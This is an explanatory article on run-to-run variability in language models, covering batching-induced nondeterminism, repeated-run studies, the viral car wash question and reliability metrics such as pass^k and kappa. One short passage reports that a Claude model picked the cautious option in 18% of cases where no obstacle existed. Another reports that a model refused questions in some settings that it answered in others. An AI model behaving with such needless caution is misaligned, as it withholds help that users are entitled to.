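A single word can have larger effects in an agent, which is a model that can use tools over many steps. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that receives a complaint about a refund. The agent might ask a clarifying question on one run, look up the account on another and pass the case to a human on a third. Each action brings back different information, so the runs become even more different.

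### Why temperature zero isn't enough

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, where the software makes no random picks, because the model's scores for possible next words can change slightly between runs.

Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

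Models often run in a format called bfloat16, which is even coarser than this and stores 1.00012 as 1. They also do a huge number of additions for every token. But rounding wouldn't make the answers vary if the computer always added the numbers in the same order.

A chip can give different results for the same calculation depending on whether it runs the calculation alone or in a batch. The AI developer Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed. When it ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, it got exactly the same result each time. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that engineers were mostly wrong in their common explanation for differing answers, which was that chips do thousands of calculations at once and might finish them in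 a different order each time.

Hosted services run several users' prompts in one batch because a chip processes them more efficiently together. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts at the end, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their traffic can change one user's answer even though no information passes between users.

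The resulting differences in score are tiny, and they change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a point where two runs split. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Everything after that word could then differ too.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens in a very small model. They had it process the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared its top choice at 32,640 points. The choice changed at 62 of them (0.19%), always at a near tie. Nothing changed when they repeated the run with the text alone, which confirms that the batch caused the changes. At a rate of 0.19%, if the changes were independent, a 300-token answer would have about a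 43% chance of at least one changed token.

A tester who tries only one text length can also miss the problem. The same kind of model gave identical scores at every batch size tried when the texts were 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens, more than half of the score gaps shifted slightly in batches of 8 or 16.

Rounding also has an effect when the temperature is above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on several kinds of chip and found that batching noticeably shifted token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but hardly changed those near 0 or 1. This may help explain why models answer small sums so consistently. If a model gives the answer 85 a probability of 99.99%, neither rounding nor an ordinary temperature setting is likely to produce a different one.

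### One prompt, a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

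The company then replaced the routines that do the additions with versions that keep the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slows the software down, because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, have since built on the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names changing batch sizes as the largest source of this variation.

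The Feynman experiment counted how many different texts the model produced, but different texts can be equally correct. The first difference between them did not affect accuracy, because Queens is part of New York City.

Yuan and colleagues measured how hardware and batch size affect test scores. They ran four models, each with seven or eight billion weights, at temperature zero on every combination of two types of chip, two or four chips at once, and three batch sizes, for 12 setups in total. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model, more than 90% of answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems differed somewhere between setups, but the standard deviation of its score was only about one percentage point.

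On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the same model's score had a standard deviation of nine points, or nearly three problems. The two models that didn't write out long reasoning varied by less than two points. Longer reasoning has more places where two possible next words are almost equally likely, and an early change has more text after it to affect.

When Yuan and colleagues switched to 32-bit numbers, which are far more precise, only 2.2% of answers to the 500 problems differed, and the variation on AIME disappeared. But 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubles memory use and running time, so few services would want to use it for everything. As a compromise, the team stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed, and memory use was 34% lower than with full 32-bit operation.

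### How many results change?

Users mainly need to know how often a rerun turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Faghih and colleagues, in their study of reworded questions, also repeated prompts word for word at temperature zero. Two runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar rates for a test of whether models call software tools correctly. On three hosted services, the result ever differed between identical runs for only 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of items. Some services label each reply with a code for the setup that produced it. Results varied to a similar degree whether or not this code had changed, so changes of setup were not the main cause of the variation.

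Agents that work through many steps can vary more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated whole tests ten times with identical settings, and the scores varied even at temperature zero. For one small Qwen model, the reported variation was larger at temperature zero (1.2%) than at 0.6 (0.7%). Since the model makes no random picks at temperature zero, the variation must have come from another source, such as rounding or the tools, and an agent's later steps can magnify it.

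Difficulty matters at least as much. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) put 100 hard questions to leading models 20 times each. GPT-5.5 answered 27 questions correctly every time, 25 incorrectly every time and 48 correctly on only some runs. Claude Opus 4.7 answered one question correctly on every run and 43 on only some runs. These figures are very different from those for tool calls, but chance affects the result far more when a model can only just solve a question.

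As with rewordings, a steady total score can hide many changed results. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model judged other models' answers. Rerunning the judge on the same answers moved the total by about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts. Much of that figure is probably because deciding how good an answer is leaves more room for doubt than checking a sum. So when a model does the grading, some of the apparent inconsistency may come from the grader.

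### What else changes in a chatbot

Most of these experiments used models without the software that consumer products add. In a product such as ChatGPT, the user's question is only part of the text that the model receives. The company adds hidden instructions, and the product may add notes from earlier conversations, web search results or tool output. Any of these can differ between two attempts, so the model may receive different text even when the user types the same question.

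The model can also change, because companies update the version behind a product name and some products automatically send different requests to different models. A search may return a recently edited page, or a tool may time out. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the seed prevents none of this.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' programs use its models. They asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 multiple-choice questions about safety and social bias through both, with and without web search, asking each question three times in every condition. Depending on the condition, the three runs disagreed on up to 21% of questions.

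With search off, the website's answers were slightly less accurate than the API's. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points and generally made answers less consistent. The model also often answered a question in one setting after refusing it in another.

The researchers collected all their data within a week to limit the effect of updates. They used the website without logging in, so memory and personal settings couldn't have contributed, although these might add variation for ordinary users. They deliberately left the hidden instructions and other features unchanged, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The API also ran at its default temperature of 1, so random sampling probably caused some of the disagreement between runs.

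### Wrong ten times out of ten

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) reports ChatGPT's answers to 719 true-or-false questions, each asked ten times. ChatGPT gave the same answer all ten times on 86.8% of the questions. It was right every time on about 73% and wrong every time on 13.9%. SciTechDaily wrote that the results were consistent in only about 73% of cases, but that figure leaves out the questions ChatGPT got wrong every time.

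The remaining 13% or so were mixed. "There were several cases where there were five true, five false," Cicek said in Washington State University's *AI gets a D*.

The questions were hard because ChatGPT had to decide whether research had supported hypotheses from marketing and management papers. The team used the free version, which ran on GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025, neither of which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The results are therefore weak evidence about familiar tasks or the best models. The answer key may also contain errors, as the researchers acknowledge, because published results can be mistaken.

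Overall, GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time, but only 16.4% of the time on hypotheses that the research had not supported, so the answer to at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been "true". A program that always answered "true" would have been perfectly consistent and scored at least 76%, almost as well as GPT-5 mini.

Removing randomness from ChatGPT wouldn't have helped with the hundred or so hypotheses it got wrong every time. The 95 or so it got right only some of the time would each have become always right or always wrong, so consistency would rise to 100% but accuracy might stay about the same. Accuracy can even fall. In Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved some eight-disk puzzles with randomness, but its accuracy at that size collapsed without it.

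Reproducible answers are still useful to developers, who can repeat a failure to check whether a change to the model fixed it. For measuring accuracy, Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling over several runs when resources allow, and 32-bit precision for a single run at temperature zero. That single run can be repeated exactly, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer was much more probable than the alternatives or ahead by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

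## What can a few chats with a model show?

Most people judge a chatbot from a handful of conversations, which can easily miss occasional failures. A model that gets a question wrong one time in ten has a 73% chance (0.9³) of answering it correctly three times in a row, so most people who asked it three times would not see it fail and might decide to trust it with that question.

### Why a claim of 99% takes 300 runs

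Suppose a model fails a question with probability *p* on every run, whatever happened on earlier runs. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record never proves that *p* is zero, but it makes high values unlikely. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The approximation is poor for very few runs and good for about 20 or more.

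| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Anyone who claims that a model fails less than 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure. If one of the 300 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%. The result applies only to the question and settings tested.

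A model can demonstrate a capability with one correct answer, but a wrong answer shows only that its failure rate isn't zero. If a model fails one run in 1,000 and a million people each ask it the same question once, about 1,000 of them will see it fail and could take a genuine screenshot.

### The car wash question

Weeraman's question about his car is one version of a question that spread across social media in February 2026. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks the model whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

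*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post from 15 February, in which four chat assistants all recommended walking. The question must be slightly older, because Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi* reproduces a post on X from 13 February by Philippe Lacour, who wrote that the idea wasn't his and that he had only wanted to check it. Other users did the same and shared their screenshots. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took the answers as proof that AI isn't intelligent, while defenders blamed users for leaving out information.

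The first large test came from Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through a single service. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich reports that Opper asked 53 models the question, with no system prompt and each provider's default settings. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive". Opper then asked every model the question ten more times.

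| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 1 or 2 | 7 |
| 0 | 33 |

Opper has a commercial interest in the result, since the same page promotes its tools as a way to make models more dependable. But the company published its data in *10x run results*, which lists each model's tally and stated reasons.

The models were right in 21% of the single runs and 20% of the 530 repeated ones, so the average hardly changed, although Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" with repeated runs. Because there were 53 models, one run of each was enough to estimate how the whole group would do, but it was a poor guide to any particular model. Of the 11 models that passed the first time, only five were right in all ten later runs. Kimi K2.5 was right in five of the ten and Perplexity's Sonar in none, while GLM-4.7, which had failed the first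 time, was right in six.

Ten runs are still too few to support some of Wunderlich's conclusions. He calls the five models with perfect scores "reliable", but a model that fails one run in ten would get a perfect score 35% of the time. He also writes that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that scored zero, but by the same arithmetic as before, each could be right on up to 26% of runs.

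At least one of the 33 can solve the problem with a different prompt. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question with the car wash 100 metres away. The model failed all 20 runs of the bare question. When Jo added instructions to work through the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right in 17 of 20. Also adding details about the user and the car raised that to 19, and the full prompt raised it to 20. The differences among these three prompts could easily be chance, so the experiment can't show which is best, but the instructions clearly helped.

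A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 100 correct answers in 100 runs. The paper calls this "perfect accuracy", but the result is also consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts, the model gave 0 and 6 correct answers in 20 runs. Testing only the short prompt, even 100 times, would not have revealed these failures.

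### Would people get it right?

Opper also had a polling company, Rapidata, put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options. Only 71.5% chose "drive". Sampling error in a poll that size is less than one percentage point, but some people may have tapped a button without reading properly. Random tapping alone is unlikely to explain the result, because 57% of the participants would have had to do it if everyone else answered correctly. It is more likely that some people skimmed the question and noticed only the short distance.

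Wunderlich compares the human figure of 71.5% with GPT-5's seven correct answers in ten runs and concludes that the model was about as reliable as the average person. But the human figure is the share of people who were right when asked once, so it doesn't measure how consistently each person answers. Most people who were right might be right every time, and most who were wrong might be wrong every time, whereas GPT-5 changed its answer from run to run. Seven out of ten is also a very rough estimate, consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

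### How distance outweighed the goal

The obvious explanation for the wrong answers is that models respond to the short distance and ignore the purpose of the trip. Li and colleagues tested this on seven models with public weights, which let them read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly instead of sampling answers.

They increased the distance in steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close. A model that fully accounted for the purpose of the trip would favor driving to the car wash at every distance, but none of the seven did. As the distance grew, their preference for walking to the car wash declined much as it did for the coffee shop, but from a lower starting point.

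For example, Qwen3-32B favored walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away by about 4,400 to 1. For a car wash at the same distance, it still favored walking by about 130 to 1. The need to bring the car greatly reduced the odds, but not enough to change the answer. The shortest tested distance at which the model favored driving was 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and 2 kilometres for the car wash.

The team also replaced parts of the question to see which mattered more. In the six models that recommended walking, changing the distance to 100 kilometres shifted the odds, on a logarithmic scale, 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the errand to buying a coffee. But 100 kilometres is an extreme replacement. With vaguer wording, such as "not far from my home", the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 19. Li and colleagues therefore treat these ratios only as a sign that distance mattered more, and base their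 conclusions on the comparison of distances.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving to the car wash in all six wordings that Li and colleagues tried. Its answer still depended on distance in the same way, but it only weakly preferred walking, even for coffee 10 metres away. In Opper's test, the same model was right only once in ten runs. Opper let it write out a reason, while Li and colleagues measured the probability of an immediate answer, so whether a model passes can depend on how the tester asks for the answer.

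A model can answer correctly without noticing that the car has to be there. On the single run, Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking.

To catch such cases, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, reverses the sensible choice. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models with perfect scores in Opper's test, was right every time when a hidden obstacle ruled out the easy option. When the obstacle was removed, it still chose the more cautious option in 18% of runs, compared with about 10% of human ratings. Some of its correct answers may therefore reflect a general preference for caution.

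### Sotala's sliding puzzle

A year before the car wash question, Kaj Sotala described a wider range of failures in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI. In one test, Sotala gave five models a three-by-three grid with six named pieces and three empty squares, and asked for the fewest moves that would turn one arrangement into another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved a piece into an occupied square, and pieces vanished from its diagrams and came back. The other four models each made at least one diagonal move, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as its "carefully reasoned" minimum, but the true minimum is 15.

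Other tasks in the post needed no search. When Sotala told models to coach a user and ask exactly one question at a time, several kept asking more than one. In a story, Claude put an object in a jacket, had the character leave the jacket in a closet, and later had her touch the object in her pocket. Sotala also quotes another user who repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy.

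The models could often name the right method when Sotala asked for it. In one chat, he first asked Claude how it would find the shortest solution to this kind of sliding puzzle, and it described a suitable algorithm. When he then gave it the original puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution. Claude already had this ability, at least with a tool, but hadn't used it when he gave it the puzzle directly.

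People who tried the puzzle on other models got mixed results. In replies to the post, they reported that o1 and o3 solved it by writing a search program, and that o4-mini-high also found a 15-move solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same search method without running it and answered 23. One commenter worked through the puzzle by hand using only text, as a model would have to without tools. He made several mistakes of the same kind, corrected them and reached 15.

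Another commenter pointed out that it's easy to check that 15 moves is the minimum, because each move shifts one piece by one square and the pieces start a total of 15 squares from their targets. None of this shows how often any of the models would succeed, because the post and most of the replies don't give a number of runs.

A few trials can easily suggest a trend. In one reply, a commenter who had played chess against three OpenAI models wondered why the newer ones seemed worse at it. He reported that o4-mini-high allowed checkmate within six moves and o3 after 16, while the older GPT-4o played 24 good moves before it made anything up. He described only one game with each model.

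Sotala went much further, concluding from his examples that current methods probably won't produce human-level general intelligence without some new breakthrough. He expected developers to fix the failures he listed but wrote that this wouldn't change his mind, because models would still fail at other things they hadn't been trained on. He had been 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture. After commenters argued that longer reasoning could teach models to check their own work, he lowered his confidence to at most 30%.

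His prediction that new failures will keep appearing is hard to test with more examples. If enough people look, they will find failures in any model that sometimes fails, whether its failure rate is rising or falling. One commenter noted that people had often declared a task beyond language models shortly before a new model solved it. Sotala replied that people had just as often wrongly expected the next model to stop making such mistakes. Choosing a list of tasks in advance and running it many times on each new model would give better evidence for either side.

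### Why shared examples mislead

People are more likely to post a model's surprising mistakes than its correct answers to easy questions. Suppose a million people ask a model something, and it answers correctly 99.9% of the time. If one in ten of those who see a mistake post it, and one in 10,000 of those who see a correct answer do, there will be about 100 posts of each kind. Someone reading them would think that the model fails half the time, 500 times the true rate.

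Researchers sometimes select failures on purpose. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as using a slotted spoon to carry water. They kept requests that a strong model failed, and when the model noticed the problem in a request, they rewrote the request to hide it better. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, handled only 54.8% of the final requests correctly. Wu and colleagues say the set exposes weaknesses and doesn't estimate how often they occur in everyday use. In a broader set of everyday questions with hidden obstacles, Li and colleagues found an average accuracy of 84.2% across 14 models. The two sets differ in other ways too, but selecting for failures probably explains a good part of the gap.

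Posts also tend to leave out the exact model and its settings, so a reader who sees only "Gemini" or "ChatGPT" on a screenshot can't tell whether either explains a wrong answer. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said that the models failing the car wash question were typically small ones or had their longer reasoning switched off. Opper's results partly support him. A reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times in ten, and the version without reasoning was never right. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right all ten times.

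News reports can also get a test's details wrong. Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială*, a Romanian report on Opper's test, opens by saying that 53 models fail it, then lists the 11 that passed the first run. It also says that Opper didn't force the models to choose between the two options, but Opper did.

The car wash question is now so famous that later models may have seen the answer in training, and Li and colleagues warn that this may have raised some of their scores. A model with web search may find the answer online instead. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, an online discussion of Opper's results, a user quotes Google's search assistant describing the question as a viral test, probably because it had just looked the question up.

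Many models still got the question wrong after it became famous, though. In *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll on Opper's website, 22 of 35 models chose to walk, including GPT-5.4 Mini. Li and colleagues also asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car. On average, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time.

### Impressive demonstrations have the same faults

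People often praise a model on equally thin evidence. In *Claude beats ChatGPT, Gemini with logical solution to real-life problem*, Fareha Naaz reports on an Instagram video, viewed more than two million times, in which a data analyst asks three chatbots the car wash question. Only Claude tells her to drive, and she calls it her favourite for its logical reasoning.

The report doesn't say which versions she used, and with different ones the same question could have produced a video in which Gemini beat Claude. In Opper's test, eight of the nine Claude models failed all ten runs, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro were right every time. Punto Informatico, summarising users' findings in February, also wrote that Gemini did best.

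People who demonstrate a model can choose which attempt to show. If a model succeeds on 20% of runs, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one success to publish. For a hard problem such as a new mathematical proof, one success may be all that matters. But a user who needs the model to do the same task every day also needs to know how the other nine attempts went.

### From an anecdote to a test

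A single odd failure can point researchers to a weakness they wouldn't have thought to look for. The first categories in Humanity's First Exam, for example, came from widely shared mistakes.

The car wash question led to a more specific finding when Li and colleagues sorted hidden obstacles into five kinds. These included services that a business doesn't offer, tools that can't do the job, and objects that have to be brought along, as in the car wash question. Models correctly answered 61.5% of the questions about bringing an object, compared with 82 to 93% for each of the other kinds. The object questions were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. The viral posts showed a real weakness but made it look much more general than it was.

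The car wash scenario seems to have been unsuitable for the team's strictest test. Its identifier is on the list of scenarios that failed validation by human raters even after a rewrite. A scenario passed only if the raters agreed on the best action, felt confident about it and found the wording natural. The list doesn't show which of these requirements the car wash scenario failed.

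## Which numbers measure consistency?

Suppose a model answers one question six times and gets it right five times. A tester could properly report 83% as the estimated chance that one run succeeds, 100% as the estimated chance that at least one of four runs succeeds, or 33% as the estimated chance that all four succeed.

### Three scores from the same runs

The first score is pass@1, which most tests report. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* criticizes many papers for reporting only this score, often from a single run per task.

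The second, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs is correct. Researchers adopted it for programming, where software can test several attempts and keep one that works.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the third, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. It is the probability that all *k* runs of a task are correct. In each run, an agent talks to a simulated customer, played by another model, and changes records in a shop's or an airline's database. The run succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer what they needed to know. A shop gets the same kind of request many times, so Yao and colleagues wanted to measure how reliably an agent would handle it. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

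If a model has probability *p* of getting an item right, and its runs are independent, the earlier formulas for rewordings also apply to repeated runs:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate both scores from *n* runs, of which *c* were correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The formulas give the fraction of all possible choices of *k* runs from the *n* that would have passed. With six runs, there are C(6, 4) = 15 choices of four. If five runs were correct, C(5, 4) = 5 of those choices contain only correct runs, so pass^4 is 5/15, or one third. Only one run was wrong, so every choice of four includes a correct run, and pass@4 is 1.

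Raising the share of correct runs to the power *k*, instead of using the counting formula, overestimates pass^k on average. It would give (5/6)⁴, or 48%, instead of 33%. If a model gets an item right half the time, its true pass^2 is 25%. In two runs, the model gets both right a quarter of the time, one right half the time and neither right a quarter of the time. Squaring the share of correct runs gives 100%, 25% and 0% in those cases, for a weighted average of 37.5%. The counting formula gives 100%, 0% and 0%, for the correct average of 25%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that raising the share to a power can count the same run more than once, which isn't the same as getting another success.

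More runs shrink the difference but don't remove it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a test of 507 business tasks, with 20 runs of each task, and gives both formulas. For a task with 16 successes in 20 runs, pass^5 is 33% by the shortcut and 28% by the counting formula. Anyone comparing pass^k scores from two papers should check that both used the same formula.

Even the counting formula is very rough for a single item. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten, and treats its estimated pass^8 of 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent that really succeeds 80% of the time would satisfy eight users in a row 16.8% of the time. With ten runs, the formula can give only 100% for ten successes, 20% for nine, 2.2% for eight and zero for fewer. Over many sets of ten runs, that agent's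 estimates would average 16.8%. The formula becomes useful when testers average it over many items.

All of this assumes that one run doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when a run changes something outside the model. If an agent cancels an order on its first run, the order is already cancelled when the second run starts, so testers have to reset the database before each run.

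### Two models that are both 90% accurate

Models with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistent they are across repeated runs, just as they can across rewordings. On a 100-item test, one model could always get the same 90 items right and the other ten wrong, while another could get every item right 90% of the time.

| | Always right on 90 items, always wrong on 10 | Right 90% of the time on every item |
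|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 66% |

To see this difference, the tester has to compute the scores for each item and then average them. Raising the overall 90% to the fourth power gives 66% for both models. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when the chance of success varies, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power *k*. A pass^k far above that value means that the runs don't behave like repeated draws with one fixed chance of success. If GPT-4o had succeeded 61% of the time on every τ-bench task, its pass^8 would have been about 2% instead of 25%, so it must have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

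Training can also raise a model's pass@1 while barely changing its pass@20. Milletarì and Kundu used the Thinkingbox tasks to compare a Qwen model with 27 billion weights before and after extra reinforcement learning. Its pass@1 rose in all five business areas, by 3.9 points in retail and 14.5 in banking support. But the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at pass@20. The researchers interpret this to mean that the training mainly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve.

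### Scores for families of questions

If the runs are independent, a tester can estimate a strict family score, like the one in Humanity's First Exam, by multiplying the pass^4 estimates for the family's four prompts. Suppose a model gets three prompts right in all six runs and the fourth right in five of six. The family's estimated score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or one third, so one wrong answer in 24 lowers the score by two-thirds.

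The leading model's errors on the exam were concentrated in a small number of families. With a strict score of 92.4%, it lost 7.6% of the credit for the 136 families, or slightly more than ten families' worth. If Kelly and colleagues used the formula above, every family with an error lost at least two-thirds of its credit, so between 11 and 15 families had errors. The model's 72 or so wrong answers then average roughly five to seven per affected family, and one prompt that failed on all six runs could account for that many. The exam's strictest score therefore seems to reflect a few prompts that this model usually gets wrong, more than occasional slips across the exam.

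Kelly and colleagues also report the Family Reliability Gap, which is a model's lenient family score minus its strict one. It ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points across 18 models. Even weak models nearly always get full marks on the lenient score, so the gap is roughly 100 minus the strict score and adds little to it.

### Flip rate and agreement rate

If a model gets 90 items right and then misses nine of those 90 when a tester rewords them, its flip rate is 10%.

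That figure doesn't show that the rewording did any harm. The second model in the table would have a flip rate of 10% even if the tester repeated the questions word for word, because it has a 10% chance of failing any item on any run, including items it got right the first time. A tester therefore needs the flip rate for plain reruns too, because only the excess over that rate can be due to the wording. The flip rate also leaves out wrong answers that become right, so it can't show on its own whether a change made the model worse overall.

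The agreement rate treats right and wrong answers alike. It is the chance that two runs of the same item give the same result, so for one item

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Six runs make 15 pairs. If five of the runs are correct, both runs are correct in ten pairs and both are wrong in none, so the estimated agreement rate is 10/15, or 67%. The first of the two imaginary models has an agreement rate of 100%, and the second has a rate of 82%.

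Agreement can also mean that a model gives the same answer each time. If a model adds 48 and 37 and gets 75 on one run and 95 on the next, the scores agree because both answers are wrong, but the answers differ. A tester can measure agreement between answers without knowing the correct one.

### Separating consistency from accuracy

High agreement can result simply from high accuracy. A model with an average accuracy of 99% can't have an agreement rate below 98%, however its errors are spread. At an average accuracy of 50%, the agreement rate can be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Ranking models by raw agreement would therefore partly repeat their ranking by accuracy. Very low accuracy also produces high agreement, since a model that is right 1% of the time has an agreement rate of at least 98%.

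Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted a consistency score that doesn't depend on how capable an agent is. They start with the variance of the results on one task, which is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and largest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

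outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)².

They then average this over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the agent gets it right half the time. The first imaginary model would score 1 and the second 0.64.

This corrects for accuracy less than it appears to. The formula (2*p* − 1)² equals twice the agreement rate minus 1, so the score is just the agreement rate on a different scale. A model that is right 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 0.96. The estimate is also too high when each task is run only a few times. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

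An earlier version of the paper described dividing the variance by *p*(1 − *p*) itself. That can't work on a single task with only right and wrong results, because the variance there equals *p*(1 − *p*), so the answer is always 1 unless the variance is zero. The published version acknowledges four readers for spotting a mistake in the earlier calculation.

Statisticians have a standard way to hold accuracy fixed, called kappa. It compares the agreement rate with the rate the model would have if its errors were spread evenly over all items:

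kappa = (agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Both imaginary models have an expected agreement of 82%, so the first gets a kappa of 1 and the second a kappa of 0, even though they are equally accurate. But the correction can badly mislead someone choosing a model. A model that is right 99.9% of the time on every item also gets 0, yet nearly everyone would prefer it to a model that gets 1 by being always right on half the items and always wrong on the rest.

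### Agreeing on the wrong answer

A model that repeats the same mistake looks perfectly consistent, and people may take that as confidence. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested how well consistency predicts correctness. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B) each answered 200 questions ten times. Each question required the model to search ten paragraphs and combine facts from two of them. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs took at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they took four or more.

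Overall, the models were right more often when they were consistent. They were right on 82 to 87% of the questions they answered consistently and 41 to 65% of those they answered inconsistently. But on the 36 hardest questions, the answer was marked wrong in 52 of the 61 cases in which a model was consistent.

That figure of 85% overstates the danger. Mehta defined hard questions as questions the four models got right less than 40% of the time on average, so most answers to them had to be wrong whether or not the model was consistent. About 30% of the 52 answers marked wrong were also marking errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the key had "Pasek & Paul". Without those errors, about 36 of the 61 answers were wrong.

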